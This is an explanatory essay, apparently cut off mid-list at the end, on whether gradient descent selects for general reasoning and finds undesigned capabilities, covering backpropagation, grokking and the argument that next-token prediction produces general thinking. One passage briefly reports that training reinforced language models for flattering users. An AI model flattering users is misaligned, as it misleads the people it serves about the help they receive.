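# Does gradient descent select for general cognitive strategies, and can it find capabilities that no one designed?

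## How gradient descent changes a network, and what would count as general or undesigned

Gradient descent is the procedure used to train nearly all modern neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random. Training repeatedly measures the network's error on a set of examples and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. After enough repetitions, the network can recognise faces, play chess or continue a paragraph of text, although no engineer wrote down the steps for doing so.

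Some researchers argue that if training strengthens whatever reduces error, it should also strengthen general methods of thinking, whether or not anyone planned for them, because a general method reduces error on many examples at once. How much of this follows depends on the details of the training procedure and on what "general", "planned" and "strengthens" mean.

### Weights, loss and the update rule

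A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, sums the products, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. Most language models use a design called the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each transformer layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward module, which transforms the list at each position separately (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*). Finally, the model turns the last token's list into one score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.

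The loss is a single number for how wrong the outputs are. For each weight, the gradient is the slope of the loss: how fast the loss rises if that weight rises a little and everything else stays put. The update rule is

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

so a weight with a positive slope goes down, a weight with a negative slope goes up, and a weight with a steep slope moves further than one with a shallow slope.

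Backpropagation finds all these slopes in one backward sweep, from the loss to the first layer. For example, in a chain of two weights, the output is w2 × w1 × input. If the input is 1, w1 is 0.5 and w2 is 2, the output is 1. If the right answer is 3 and the loss is half the squared error, the slope at the output is 1 − 3 = −2. The slope for w2 is −2 × 0.5 = −1, because 0.5 is the signal that reaches it. The slope for w1 is −2 × 2 = −4, because w2 doubles w1's contribution. If w2 were zero, the slope for w1 would also be zero, and the update would leave w1 unchanged, however useful its signal might later be. In general, an earlier weight gets a nonzero slope only if later parts of the network already use its output.

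In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training a language model, the task is to predict the next token of existing text. The loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Training averages this loss over a very large number of positions in the text. The formula has no terms for grammar, arithmetic or geography, so they affect the loss only where they change the probability of the next token.

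In reinforcement learning, the other main source of updates, the network produces an answer or a move, a scoring procedure grades it, and the updates make high-scoring outputs more likely. The update rule is usually the same, but the examples come from the network's own attempts. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) calls reinforcement learning the dominant way of adapting language models after pretraining.

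### Two features and four examples

A very small predictor shows how gradient descent treats a pattern that many examples share. It is trained on four examples. Feature A is present in all four, and feature B in only one. The predictor adds the weights of the features present in an example and converts the sum into a probability that the label is 1. Both weights start at zero, so its first prediction for every example is 0.5. With cross-entropy loss, each example contributes (prediction − label) to the gradient for the weight of each feature it contains, and nothing to the others.

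Suppose all four labels are 1. Each example contributes −0.5 to A, so A's average is −0.5. Only one example contributes to B, so B's average is −0.5 ÷ 4 = −0.125, and A's update is four times as large as B's.

If the example with B is relabeled 0, three examples still contribute −0.5 to A, but the fourth contributes +0.5, so A's average becomes −0.25. B's average becomes +0.125. A's weight therefore goes up and B's goes down, and the predictor begins to learn the rule "predict 1 unless B is present." The exception takes several updates to learn. With a step size of 1, the first update raises the predicted probability of a 1 on the example with B from 0.5 to 0.53. That probability reaches 0.55 by the third update and drops below 0.5 only at the ninth, although the average loss falls the whole time.

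Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed that this explains much of why trained networks work on examples they never saw. Suppose a network can improve on each of two examples in two ways, one specific to that example and one shared by both. When the gradients are added, the shared direction counts twice and each specific direction once. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, built a toy dataset with a linear model and squared error where the shared feature gets four times the gradient of the others. When they removed the shared feature, gradient descent fitted each example separately through its own weight. Chatterjee also tested the idea on a small real network by shuffling some of the labels in a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The network eventually fitted every label, right or wrong, but learned the correctly labelled digits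 sooner.

It is less clear how much of training this intuition covers. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) raises the objection that it holds only at the very beginning, while the network still gets most examples wrong. Once the network handles the ordinary examples, a small set of difficult ones dominates the gradient. Chatterjee's own measurements are consistent with this. When a quarter or a half of the labels were shuffled, the mislabelled digits became the main source of further loss reduction after the network had fitted the rest. So it seems fairly safe to say that common patterns have an early advantage, but not that they dominate throughout training.

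A shared pattern can also be shallow. When every label is 1, all four predictions approach 1 as A's weight grows, so the errors shrink, and B's gradient shrinks with them. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyzes this effect under cross-entropy loss, in which the feature the network learns fastest removes the error signal that other useful features would have needed. An earlier paper, *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), gives an example using pictures of cats and dogs, altered so that light intensity gave away the animal. Gradient descent strengthened the network's use of brightness because it lowered the loss on many examples, and the network did not learn whiskers or body shape, though both were still visible.

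The factor of four applies to plain gradient descent, which developers rarely use to train language models. They usually use Adam, a variant that rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, trained a small GPT-2 model both ways. The plain method made little or no progress on predicting rare words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency. Their simplified stand-in for Adam uses each gradient's sign but not its size, so A and B would take first steps of equal length under it. Wang and colleagues found that Muon, a newer method, learns rare facts better than Adam does. Both results concern rare things to predict rather than rare input features, but the arithmetic is similar. The bias towards shared patterns therefore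 depends partly on which method engineers choose, and arguments about gradient descent should probably specify the kind they mean.

### What "select" means for a single network

Writers often say that training "selects for" certain components. Elmore, in *AI is found, not designed*, describes training as a huge search over possible settings of the weights, and Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, compares it to human evolution but grants that the analogy is imperfect. Selection in the ordinary sense needs several candidates. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* gives a definition along those lines, which it credits to Abram Demski: a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best. Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, drops the requirement that the winners reproduce, but still requires that some members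 of a population last longer than others.

The post *Optimisation* classes gradient descent as a selective process. One reader objected in the comments that gradient descent has only one network, with no pool of candidates, no rejection and no real competition. Another reader replied that the candidates are all the small steps available from the current weights, and the gradient determines which one is taken.

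Mathematical results support both sides of that exchange. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from an equation that splits any change in a population's average into a part due to some variants becoming more common, while each stays the same, and a part due to the variants themselves changing. A single network has no variants that could become more common, so on a literal reading the first part is zero. But Frank also shows that as the variants get closer together, the first part approaches a gradient step. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, reach a similar result without a population. Their procedure makes a small random change to one network, keeps it if the loss does not rise, and otherwise keeps it only with some probability. For very small changes,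 this amounts to gradient descent plus random noise.

The match does not hold for more complex kinds of evolution. Whitelam and colleagues say that schemes with communicating populations, or with mutations to the network's wiring, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. Evolution strategies fall somewhere between gradient descent and these kinds of evolution. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes them as adding random noise to many copies of a network, scoring each copy, and using the scores to update one central set of weights. Many variants are scored, but no single copy replaces the rest. Qiu and colleagues have applied this method to language models with billions of weights.

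For one network under gradient descent, a modest sense of "select" is enough. Training selects for a component if the updates strengthened it because doing so lowered the loss, given the weights at the time. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) summarises a similar view from philosophy of mind, that an internal state can acquire a function through learning as well as through natural selection. Selection in this sense implies little about how good or necessary a component is. Gradient descent never compares two finished designs, so a far better method does not affect the updates if reaching it would take a large jump in the weights. A component can also gain strength without being needed. When all four labels were 1, B's weight rose too, although A alone would have been enough.

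### "General" and "undesigned"

A general strategy is a procedure that works beyond the training examples because it uses structure they share. People use "general" in at least three senses. The weakest is working on *unseen inputs* of a familiar kind, which an ordinary test on held-out examples measures. Another is *reuse across tasks*, where the same component does its job in several training tasks. Showing reuse requires looking inside the network, for instance by disabling the component and checking whether performance drops on all of those tasks. The third is *transfer*, which is success on a task that was absent from training and has to be tested on such a task. A component that serves many training tasks might be useless for a new one, so evidence of reuse does not establish transfer.

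"No one designed it" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that no one wrote the procedure by hand, which is true of everything a network learns. Elmore makes this point when she says that engineers build the process that finds the network. A stronger claim is that a capability was *untargeted*, meaning that no one chose training data, a task or a reward to produce it. A capability is *unforeseen* if neither developers nor forecasters predicted it before someone observed it. Developers can be surprised by a capability they targeted, and they can use the trend in earlier models to predict one they did not target.

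A spelling corrector trained on pairs of misspelt and correct words is general in the sense of handling unseen inputs if it corrects a misspelling that was not in its training set. It has only one task, so it cannot reuse a strategy across tasks, and there is no particular reason to expect it to fix grammar. No one wrote its rules by hand, but its developers intended and expected it to correct spelling.

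A chess network that learns by reinforcement from wins and losses is a harder case. It has to cope with unseen positions, because almost every game soon reaches one, but transfer would need a separate test, such as a variant of chess with one rule changed. Suppose the network develops a habit of giving up a pawn for long-term pressure. The habit is targeted at the level of the game, because it helps earn the developers' chosen reward for winning, but untargeted at the level of the technique, because no one rewarded the habit itself. People can shift between these two levels when they call an ability undesigned, so it helps to ask which one they mean.

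Another example is a language model that can translate between French and English after pretraining on web text. If its developers only gathered text and minimised next-token loss, translation was untargeted, even though the text contained many translated passages. If they added parallel French and English documents to improve translation, it was targeted, even though the loss and update rule were the same. The model would be reusing a component if the one that handles meaning in both languages also served another task, such as summarising. Translation between two languages that never appeared side by side in training would be better evidence of transfer than translation between French and English. Whether the skill was unforeseen depends on when the model was trained. Translation may have surprised the developers of the first such model, but they would almost certainly have expected it from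 the next.

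## The argument that training for prediction produces general thinking

A language model that picks up translation because it lowers next-token loss is a small case of a broader argument about pretraining. The argument says that predicting text, if training pushes it far enough, produces general methods of thinking as a by-product. Several people have contributed parts of it. In full, it has five premises:

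1. Training strengthens whatever lowers the loss, whether or not the designers had it in mind.
2. No network can predict text very well without modelling whatever produced the text.
3. Many examples strengthen machinery that serves many predictions.
4. Such machinery costs less than a separate trick for each kind of prediction.
5. A series of small improvements leads to it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, state the first premise in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say gradient descent keeps amplifying traits that score well on some measure of behaviour, and they compare the developers' role to natural selection's rather than an engineer's. They defend the second premise in another supplement, *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, and Yudkowsky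 had made a similar case in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it.

Sutskever is also a main source for the idea that shared machinery is useful and compact. In a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, he treated prediction as a form of compression. The ideal compressor finds the shortest program that prints the data, and one rule that covers a thousand cases is shorter than a thousand separate entries. He also described gradient descent as a search over the small programs that a network can run, and called it a miracle that the search works. This comes close to the fifth premise, but it does not explain why each small step towards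 a general program should help. Whether general machinery is more compact in a network, and whether small steps lead to it, are mostly questions for experiments. Reasoning about prediction is more useful for assessing the first three premises.

### Lower loss and the designers' intentions

The premise that training strengthens whatever lowers the loss nearly restates the update rule, which has no term for anyone's intentions. But the premise holds only for what lowers the loss through a small change to the current weights.

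Yudkowsky and Soares say that training often reinforced language models for flattering users, and that the training data does not clearly distinguish helping people from getting them to say they have been helped. Both fit the data equally well, so the updates do not favour the one the developers wanted. This supports the premise, but it also shows that the premise gives little reason to expect general thinking, because training strengthened flattery, a fairly shallow habit, for the same reason that it would strengthen a good method of reasoning.

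### What a very good predictor must contain

Yudkowsky and Soares use an imagined internet transcript to support the premise that good prediction requires a model of the text's source. In the transcript, a student asks a physics professor a question, and the professor thinks in silence, then answers. To predict the answer accurately, a model has to predict the professor's understanding of the question, knowledge of physics, and way of applying that knowledge. They conclude that a model able to predict a new answer the first time it appeared would have to be able to reason about new physics at least as well as the professor.

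This seems right about a predictor that good, but it does not show that training would produce one. A model can lower its loss on the transcript without learning any physics, because most tokens in an answer follow from grammar, tone and the wording of the question. Suppose only 10 of an answer's 100 tokens depend on the physics. A model that gives each of those 10 tokens a probability of 0.05, and each of the other 90 a probability of 0.5, has an average loss of 0.92. If it learned enough physics to give the 10 tokens a probability of 0.5 as well, its average loss would drop to 0.69. But if only one token in a million of the training text belongs to a passage like this, that improvement lowers the average training loss by just 0.00000023. The gain would be larger if the same physics also helped the model predict textbooks, exam answers and engineering forums, so the argument depends on its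 premise about shared machinery.

Ranard (2026), in *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, designed a test that resembles the professor example. A model reads part of a technical paper and writes a forecast of the hidden part that follows, usually the rest of an equation. A separate model then assigns a probability to the real continuation, once with the forecast and once without it. For comparison, Ranard also replaces the forecast with a piece of the recent text. If the forecast raises the probability more than the recent text does, it probably contains information about the hidden part.

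Yudkowsky argued in a 2023 post that training on human text need not limit a model to human ability, because predicting a text can take more ability than producing it. Someone making up nonsense words can write anything, but a model has to work out which nonsense word comes next. Similarly, scientists write the results section of a paper after seeing how the experiment turned out, but to predict that section well, a model would have to predict the outcome.

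### Text that no feasible predictor can learn

The most extreme example in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* involves a hash function, which turns any text into a short, scrambled-looking string called a hash. The hash is quick to compute, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover the text from it if the function is a good one. A person can easily fill a web page with hashes, each followed by its original text, because they can choose the texts first. A model reads the page from left to right, so it gets each hash before the text and can predict the text only by recovering it from the hash. Yudkowsky also imagines a list that gives the product of two prime numbers before the primes themselves. He grants that GPT models will not be able to predict the primes when the primes are large.

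These examples show that next-token loss can keep falling after a model reaches human ability, but not that any model will get that far. With hashes, it almost certainly will not. A slightly better attempt at breaking a good hash does not give a slightly better prediction, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. In the discussion below the post, even a reader who defended Yudkowsky accepted that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular system can reach. Another critic compared this to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a network trained on this game might win only a third of the time.

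Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) formalize this distinction in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They divide the information in a dataset into epiplexity, which is the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn, and a remainder that this observer cannot predict. One rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. The area is small for hashes and randomly generated keys, because the loss hardly falls, and for very repetitive text, because the loss falls almost at once. It is large for complicated but learnable text, because the loss keeps falling for a long time.

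Their work also complicates the idea that a good predictor has to model whatever produced the text. A pseudorandom number generator can be a short program, but its output looks random to any observer with realistic computing power who lacks the secret starting value. A simple process can therefore leave such an observer almost nothing to learn. Conway's Game of Life also has simple rules, which determine which cells of a grid are on or off at each step, but running them produces shapes that move and interact in regular ways that an observer can learn. An observer with unlimited computing power could just run the rules, but a limited one does better by learning how the shapes behave, even though the rules don't mention shapes. A language model might likewise predict people's writing with concepts that the writers never used.

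### Predicting what people say and predicting what is true

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows mathematically that minimising next-token loss leads to models whose output, even over whole passages, is statistically indistinguishable from the source. It builds on Andrew Yao's 1982 proof that any test that can tell a stretch of bits from random bits can be turned into a predictor that guesses the next bit better than chance. A detectable flaw in a longer passage is therefore a sign that next-token prediction could still improve. Like the professor example, though, this describes a model that has already reached a very low loss.

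Text that looks like human writing can also be false. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) grants that a model must learn some mathematics to continue "5 + 4 =" correctly. But it contrasts this with a prompt that asks the model to complete a sentence stating the solution to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The most likely continuation is not a solution, because people who write about alignment keep saying that nobody has one. Even if the model contained the answer, it would give it a low probability.

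In the 2023 interview, Sutskever suggested getting around this problem by asking the model what a person with great insight and ability would do. No such person may exist, but a model that has learned how ordinary people's thoughts lead to their behaviour might be able to extrapolate. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* considers a similar trick, a prompt that claims to come from an alignment textbook in 2050. It points out that on today's internet, such a passage would most likely come from a discussion of prompting or from a very strange forum. So the model may predict more text of that kind, however much it has learned.

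The post also points out that many different accounts of human psychology are consistent with the same text, especially when the text is noisy and comes from many authors. Better prompting would not solve this problem, because even a perfect reasoner would have to divide its confidence among those accounts. Scientists can run experiments to rule some of them out, but a model in pretraining gets only a fixed body of text. The model may need some account of the people who wrote the text, but learning to predict it does not guarantee that the account is right.

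Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, rejects the premise more completely. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he said that language models mimic people, who have models of the world, and can therefore predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Taken literally, this claim conflicts with forecasting results. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, AI systems were approaching the accuracy of the combined human forecasts on the website Metaculus by May 2026, but were still far behind professional forecasters. These results can't be credited to next-token prediction alone because, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, developers have added reinforcement learning since GPT-2 and the first GPT-3, which were trained only on prediction. Sutton also defines prediction more strictly, requiring that a system change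 when events surprise it, and he says that language models do not.

### Machinery that many predictions share

Compression can measure how much two prediction tasks have in common. A token that a model gives a high probability needs only a short code, and the length of the code is the cross-entropy loss in different units. In his talk, Sutskever compared compressing two files separately with compressing them joined together. A good enough compressor should do no worse on the joined file, because it could treat the two parts separately. Suppose the files shrink to 40 and 30 megabytes separately, but to 60 together. The 10 megabytes saved come from structure that the files share. If one file is a large body of ordinary text and the other contains a task that people care about, learning the first should help with the second.

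The ideal compressor in this argument searches over all computer programs, and Sutskever said that no one can compute it. A real network falls short of it by an unknown amount. Sutskever also acknowledged that the first file might be useless for the task, for instance if it is random.

Gradient descent can strengthen a shared component, as it did the weight of feature A, but examples that share a component can also push it in different directions. For example, one component might add numbers in passages about prices, ages and clock times. Prices and ages both carry at ten, but minutes carry at sixty, so ten to four plus twenty minutes is ten past four. If the network cannot yet tell clock times apart from other numbers, the passages about clock times will push some of the component's weights the wrong way for prices. The network would need another component to separate the cases. This also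 assumes that a rough version of the adding component already exists, because otherwise the examples have nothing in common to strengthen.

A model with lower loss does not always have more general machinery. Finzi and colleagues found that some ways of ordering the same data led models to learn more structural information and perform better on data unlike the training set, even though their training loss was worse. They also found that epiplexity, their measure of this structural information, tends to correlate with better performance on such data, which helps explain why pretraining on text transfers more broadly than pretraining on images. But they stress that higher epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task.

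By November 2025, Sutskever was less impressed with the results. He told Patel in a second interview that current models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." His remark is compatible with the claim that prediction builds some shared machinery, but it is a fairly large concession about how general that machinery is.

### Squirrels and the easiest mechanism

Yudkowsky and Soares also write in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* that gradient descent tends to settle on whichever mechanism most easily makes behaviour more useful right away, which seems to count against general thinking. Their example from nature is the squirrel. A squirrel could in principle store nuts as part of a plan, because it understands that winter is cold, that food will be scarce and that it must survive to have young. But this would take a very sophisticated brain, and the ancestors of squirrels had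 to survive the winter long before they could have had one. Those with a slight instinct to hide nuts survived a little more often, and over many generations the instinct became a compulsion. It does not work all that well, since the few studies that Yudkowsky and Soares cite found that squirrels fail to recover more than 70 percent of the nuts they hide.

This fits with the claim of generality if the easy mechanisms eventually stop reducing error. A language model can learn early on which words tend to follow each other, and that removes a lot of error. Word habits cannot remove much of what remains, and some of it depends on arithmetic, physics or people's motives. Later updates can then strengthen mechanisms that deal with these. On this view, general methods develop late, and only if they remove error that the easy mechanisms leave behind and can be reached by small steps. The squirrel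 seems to have failed the second condition. Planning might well have helped it, for example by letting it choose hiding places that were easier to remember, but no small change to a squirrel's brain would have produced planning. An easy mechanism can also shrink the error signal that a better one needs, as brightness did with the altered pictures of cats and dogs.

The early mechanisms do not necessarily disappear when a general one arrives. People understand nutrition and still crave sugar, because the taste for sweet things came first. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly use this to argue about motives, and they expect a very capable AI to keep a mess of drives that it picked up along the way. (They also expect pure prediction to build internal parts that steer, which is a further claim.)

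*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* offers a "wild guess" that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, is an enormous collection of relatively shallow memorised patterns that overlap and interact a lot, plus some deeper structures. One reason is that the model has 126 layers with about four steps in each, so it can perform only about 500 steps in a row before it outputs a token. The limit is looser for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and build on them, and the paper adds that the models of 2025 already seemed less shallow. This is still a much more modest view of language models than the claim that they reason as well as a physics professor.

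### The comparison with evolution

The squirrel example is part of a larger analogy to natural selection, which favoured only survival and reproduction but produced people who can do physics. This is good evidence that a blind process can produce general thinking without selecting for it directly. It is much weaker evidence that such a process usually will, since natural selection also shaped millions of species that can't do physics.

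Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out a difference that makes the analogy less helpful here. Natural selection had to fit its designs into a genome of 3 billion bases, or around 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. The genome had no room for separate instructions for every situation, so simple solutions had a large advantage. Llama 3.1 405B, at two bytes per weight, takes up about 810 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times as much. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent still has some bias towards simpler solutions, but a much weaker one. If so, evolution was under more pressure to find general solutions than gradient descent is. They also mention that evolution has the advantage of being able to try out different ways of building an organism, while gradient descent only fills in a fixed design.

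A training run also may not be the right thing to compare with evolution. *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* shows that, under certain assumptions, a lineage changes in the same way as a network trained by noisy gradient ascent on the logarithm of fitness. But in this model, evolution changes the network's starting weights and its learning rule, so an ordinary training run corresponds to a single lifetime. However, a training run can include far more language than a person hears in a lifetime. Grimmer estimates that a line of parents and children hearing 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years would hear 730 billion words. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, and current models often train on trillions.

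Steven Byrnes makes a related objection in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, written in the days of GPT-3. He thinks that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the breadth of human abilities) is unlikely to come about in the way the analogy suggests. In the analogy, people write an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, that searches for an inner one. The search does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm it finds is generally intelligent without further help from the outer one. Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the code that engineers write, and learning within a lifetime to the training run.

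Byrnes argues that automated search works best for finding algorithms that need little compute to run but are very complicated, such as the rules for recognising a truck in a picture. Learning algorithms need a lot of compute to run but rest on fairly simple principles, so it makes more sense for people to design them, as they always have. He adds that people keep learning while they work on a hard problem, and that GPT-3 does not learn this way.

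Byrnes therefore doubts that gradient descent will find a new general method of *learning*. He accepts that it can find complicated knowledge that no one wrote down, and he calls GPT-3 great evidence that a simple method designed by people can learn a common-sense model of the world. He also conceded that GPT-3 learns in a limited sense, because its later layers apply what its earlier layers have worked out, but he did not think this would be enough for AGI. Researchers have since made a separate subject of how much a network can learn from its prompt.

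Other critics think that selective breeding is a better comparison than natural selection. Developers choose the text, tasks and rewards, much as breeders choose which dogs to breed and what conditions they live in. This usefully corrects anyone who takes the first premise to mean that developers have no influence over what a network learns, but it does not refute the premise. People bred dogs to be friendly, and dogs reportedly also have less of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, which no breeder set out to achieve. Developers can similarly train a model to give better physics answers without choosing the method inside the network that produces them. The comparison is also imperfect because breeders must wait for useful mutations, while gradient descent calculates which way to adjust every weight.

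In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Alexander uses evolution to make the narrower point that a training objective does not describe the computation it produces. Evolution shaped human brains for reproduction, but people do not think about reproduction when they solve a maths problem. He also draws a closer parallel with the brain's own learning, which many neuroscientists believe works largely by predicting what the senses will detect next. No one concludes from this that people only predict sensations.

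Alexander gives an example from researchers at Anthropic, who studied how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude has to keep track of how many characters are already on the line. Alexander explains that a separate dimension for each possible count would take 100 dimensions on a 100-character line, while a single dimension would be too imprecise. Claude instead represents the counts along helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves. Engineers did not design this mechanism, and it would be hard to guess from the words "next-token prediction". But it is fairly narrow, so it is better evidence that training finds mechanisms no one designed than that it finds general thinking. Alexander's point implies that we can't conclude from the training objective either that a language model can only be doing crude word statistics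 or that it must be reasoning.

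## When training prefers a general rule to memorised answers

The argument from prediction assumes that a mechanism shared across cases takes up less of a network's capacity than a separate trick for each case. Researchers have tested this on tasks small enough for a network to memorise every training answer, so training could produce either a general rule or a complete table of answers.

### Grokking

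In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained a small transformer to fill in the gaps in arithmetic tables. The arithmetic was mostly modular, meaning that the numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. With a modulus of 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96, and 96 + 2 is 1. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn about 5 only from equations that contained 5.

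In the main example, the network trained on half of all the equations for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of these right in under 1,000 training steps. It showed very little sign of solving the other half until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues named this late improvement grokking. The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. In a task about combining permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30 percent of the equations in training, a 1 percent cut in the training data made the typical delay 40 to 50 percent longer. With much larger training sets, performance on seen and unseen equations improved at roughly the same time.

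The cause of the change is puzzling, because the model had been getting the training examples right for a very long time and gradient descent had little error left to remove.

### The trigonometric algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes once it has found the rule. Their experiment is easy to confuse with the earlier one. They used addition with a modulus of 113, and trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. They also used weight decay, a penalty that pushes all weights towards zero. Their one-layer transformer learned the training pairs quickly and solved the unseen pairs after about 10,000 passes through the training set. By then it was using this procedure:

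1. The first layer turns each number into an angle. The 113 numbers sit evenly spaced around a circle, about 3.19 degrees apart, and the network represents each one by the sine and cosine of its angle.
2. The attention and feed-forward modules add the two angles. They do this with the school identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. The output weights compare the result with every possible answer. For each candidate, they compute the cosine of the difference between the summed angle and the candidate's angle. This is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.
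4. The network does the same on several circles at once and adds up the cosines.

For example, 60 + 70 is 130, which wraps round to 17. On the basic circle, 60 sits at 191 degrees and 70 at 223 degrees. They add up to 414 degrees, which is the same as 54 degrees, where 17 sits. But 18 is only three degrees further on, and its cosine is 0.998, so one circle hardly separates the right answer from its neighbour. The network used five other circles, on which neighbouring numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as far apart. The cosine for 17 is 1 on all five, which makes 5 in total. For 18 the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, or about −2 in total. (This counts the circles equally, which the real network need not do.)

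Nanda and colleagues checked this by removing parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while keeping only these five in the output improved it by 70 percent. So the network was using the procedure, and the rest of the output was mostly noise.

They then applied the same method to earlier versions of the network. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the answers and the five frequencies had no effect. From then until about pass 9,400, the training answers depended increasingly on the frequencies, although accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. Weight decay cleared away the memorised answers only in the last stage, up to about pass 14,000, when the test loss suddenly dropped. A general component can therefore grow for a long time before it shows in the network's performance.

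Nobody designed the trigonometric method, and the training data contained only sums and their answers, although the researchers did choose the task. The method is general only in the narrow sense that it works on unseen pairs from the same table. There is no particular reason to expect a network that adds modulo 113 this way to be able to add modulo 97.

### Why a network might drop its stored answers

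Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer an explanation based on weight decay. In their experiments, training minimises

cross-entropy loss + α × ½ × (size of the weights)²

where α sets the strength of the penalty, and the size is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Once every training answer is right, a network can still reduce cross-entropy by becoming more confident. For this it needs higher scores for the right answers, and therefore larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit (a group of components that together compute an answer) is *efficient* if it gives high scores with small weights. If a network contains both a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one, gradient descent can lower the total by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the other.

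A more efficient general circuit produces grokking if it also forms more slowly than the memorising one. Varma and colleagues built a simple simulation with two fixed tables of answers, one of which was also right on the test set. When this general table was less efficient, its contribution never grew. When it was as quick to learn as the memorising table, test performance improved from the start.

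Whether the general circuit is more efficient depends on the size of the training set. A memorising circuit has to store something extra for nearly every new example, while a general one already gives the right answer. Varma and colleagues tested this by training some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, but networks that used the trigonometric algorithm did not. Memorising should therefore be more efficient for very small training sets, and there should be a critical size at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

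This led to the prediction that a network that has learned the general rule should lose it if training continues on too few examples, even though the rule still gets every one of those examples right. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full addition table until they were perfect, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the rest of the table fell to nearly zero, which they called *ungrokking*. As they had predicted, the drop came at the same size whatever the strength of the weight decay, and they found similar results on other tasks. They also trained 200 networks on training sets slightly above the estimated critical size. At least six ended up with partial accuracy, including one at 83 percent, as one would expect if the two circuits were about equally efficient.

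This is good evidence, because it is hard to see why else a network would unlearn a correct rule without being trained on any counterexample. But it is incomplete. Power and colleagues' division example used no weight decay, whereas Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, though more weakly than weight decay does. They leave open why general circuits form more slowly, and they expect the switch to be sharp only in tasks with two clusters of solutions, since a language model uses many circuits that differ widely in efficiency and in how quickly they form.

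Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace the delay to the overall size of the weights. Large weights can fit the training data easily, but good test performance requires a size within a narrower range. If a network starts with very large weights, it fits its training set early, but its weights take a long time to shrink into that range. Using this explanation, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. The long delay is therefore partly a product of the training set-up. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found grokking in simpler statistical methods such as linear regression, and suggest that it may be possible wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution.

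### Two ways of predicting

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turn the competition between rules and memory into a formula. Their networks memorise or generalise over whole tasks rather than single answers. Each training sequence comes from one of a fixed number of tasks, and the network has to work out from the earlier part of the sequence what comes next, which is a form of in-context learning. They used three settings:

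- **Balls and urns.** Each task is an urn with its own mix of ball types. The network sees a series of draws and predicts the next one.
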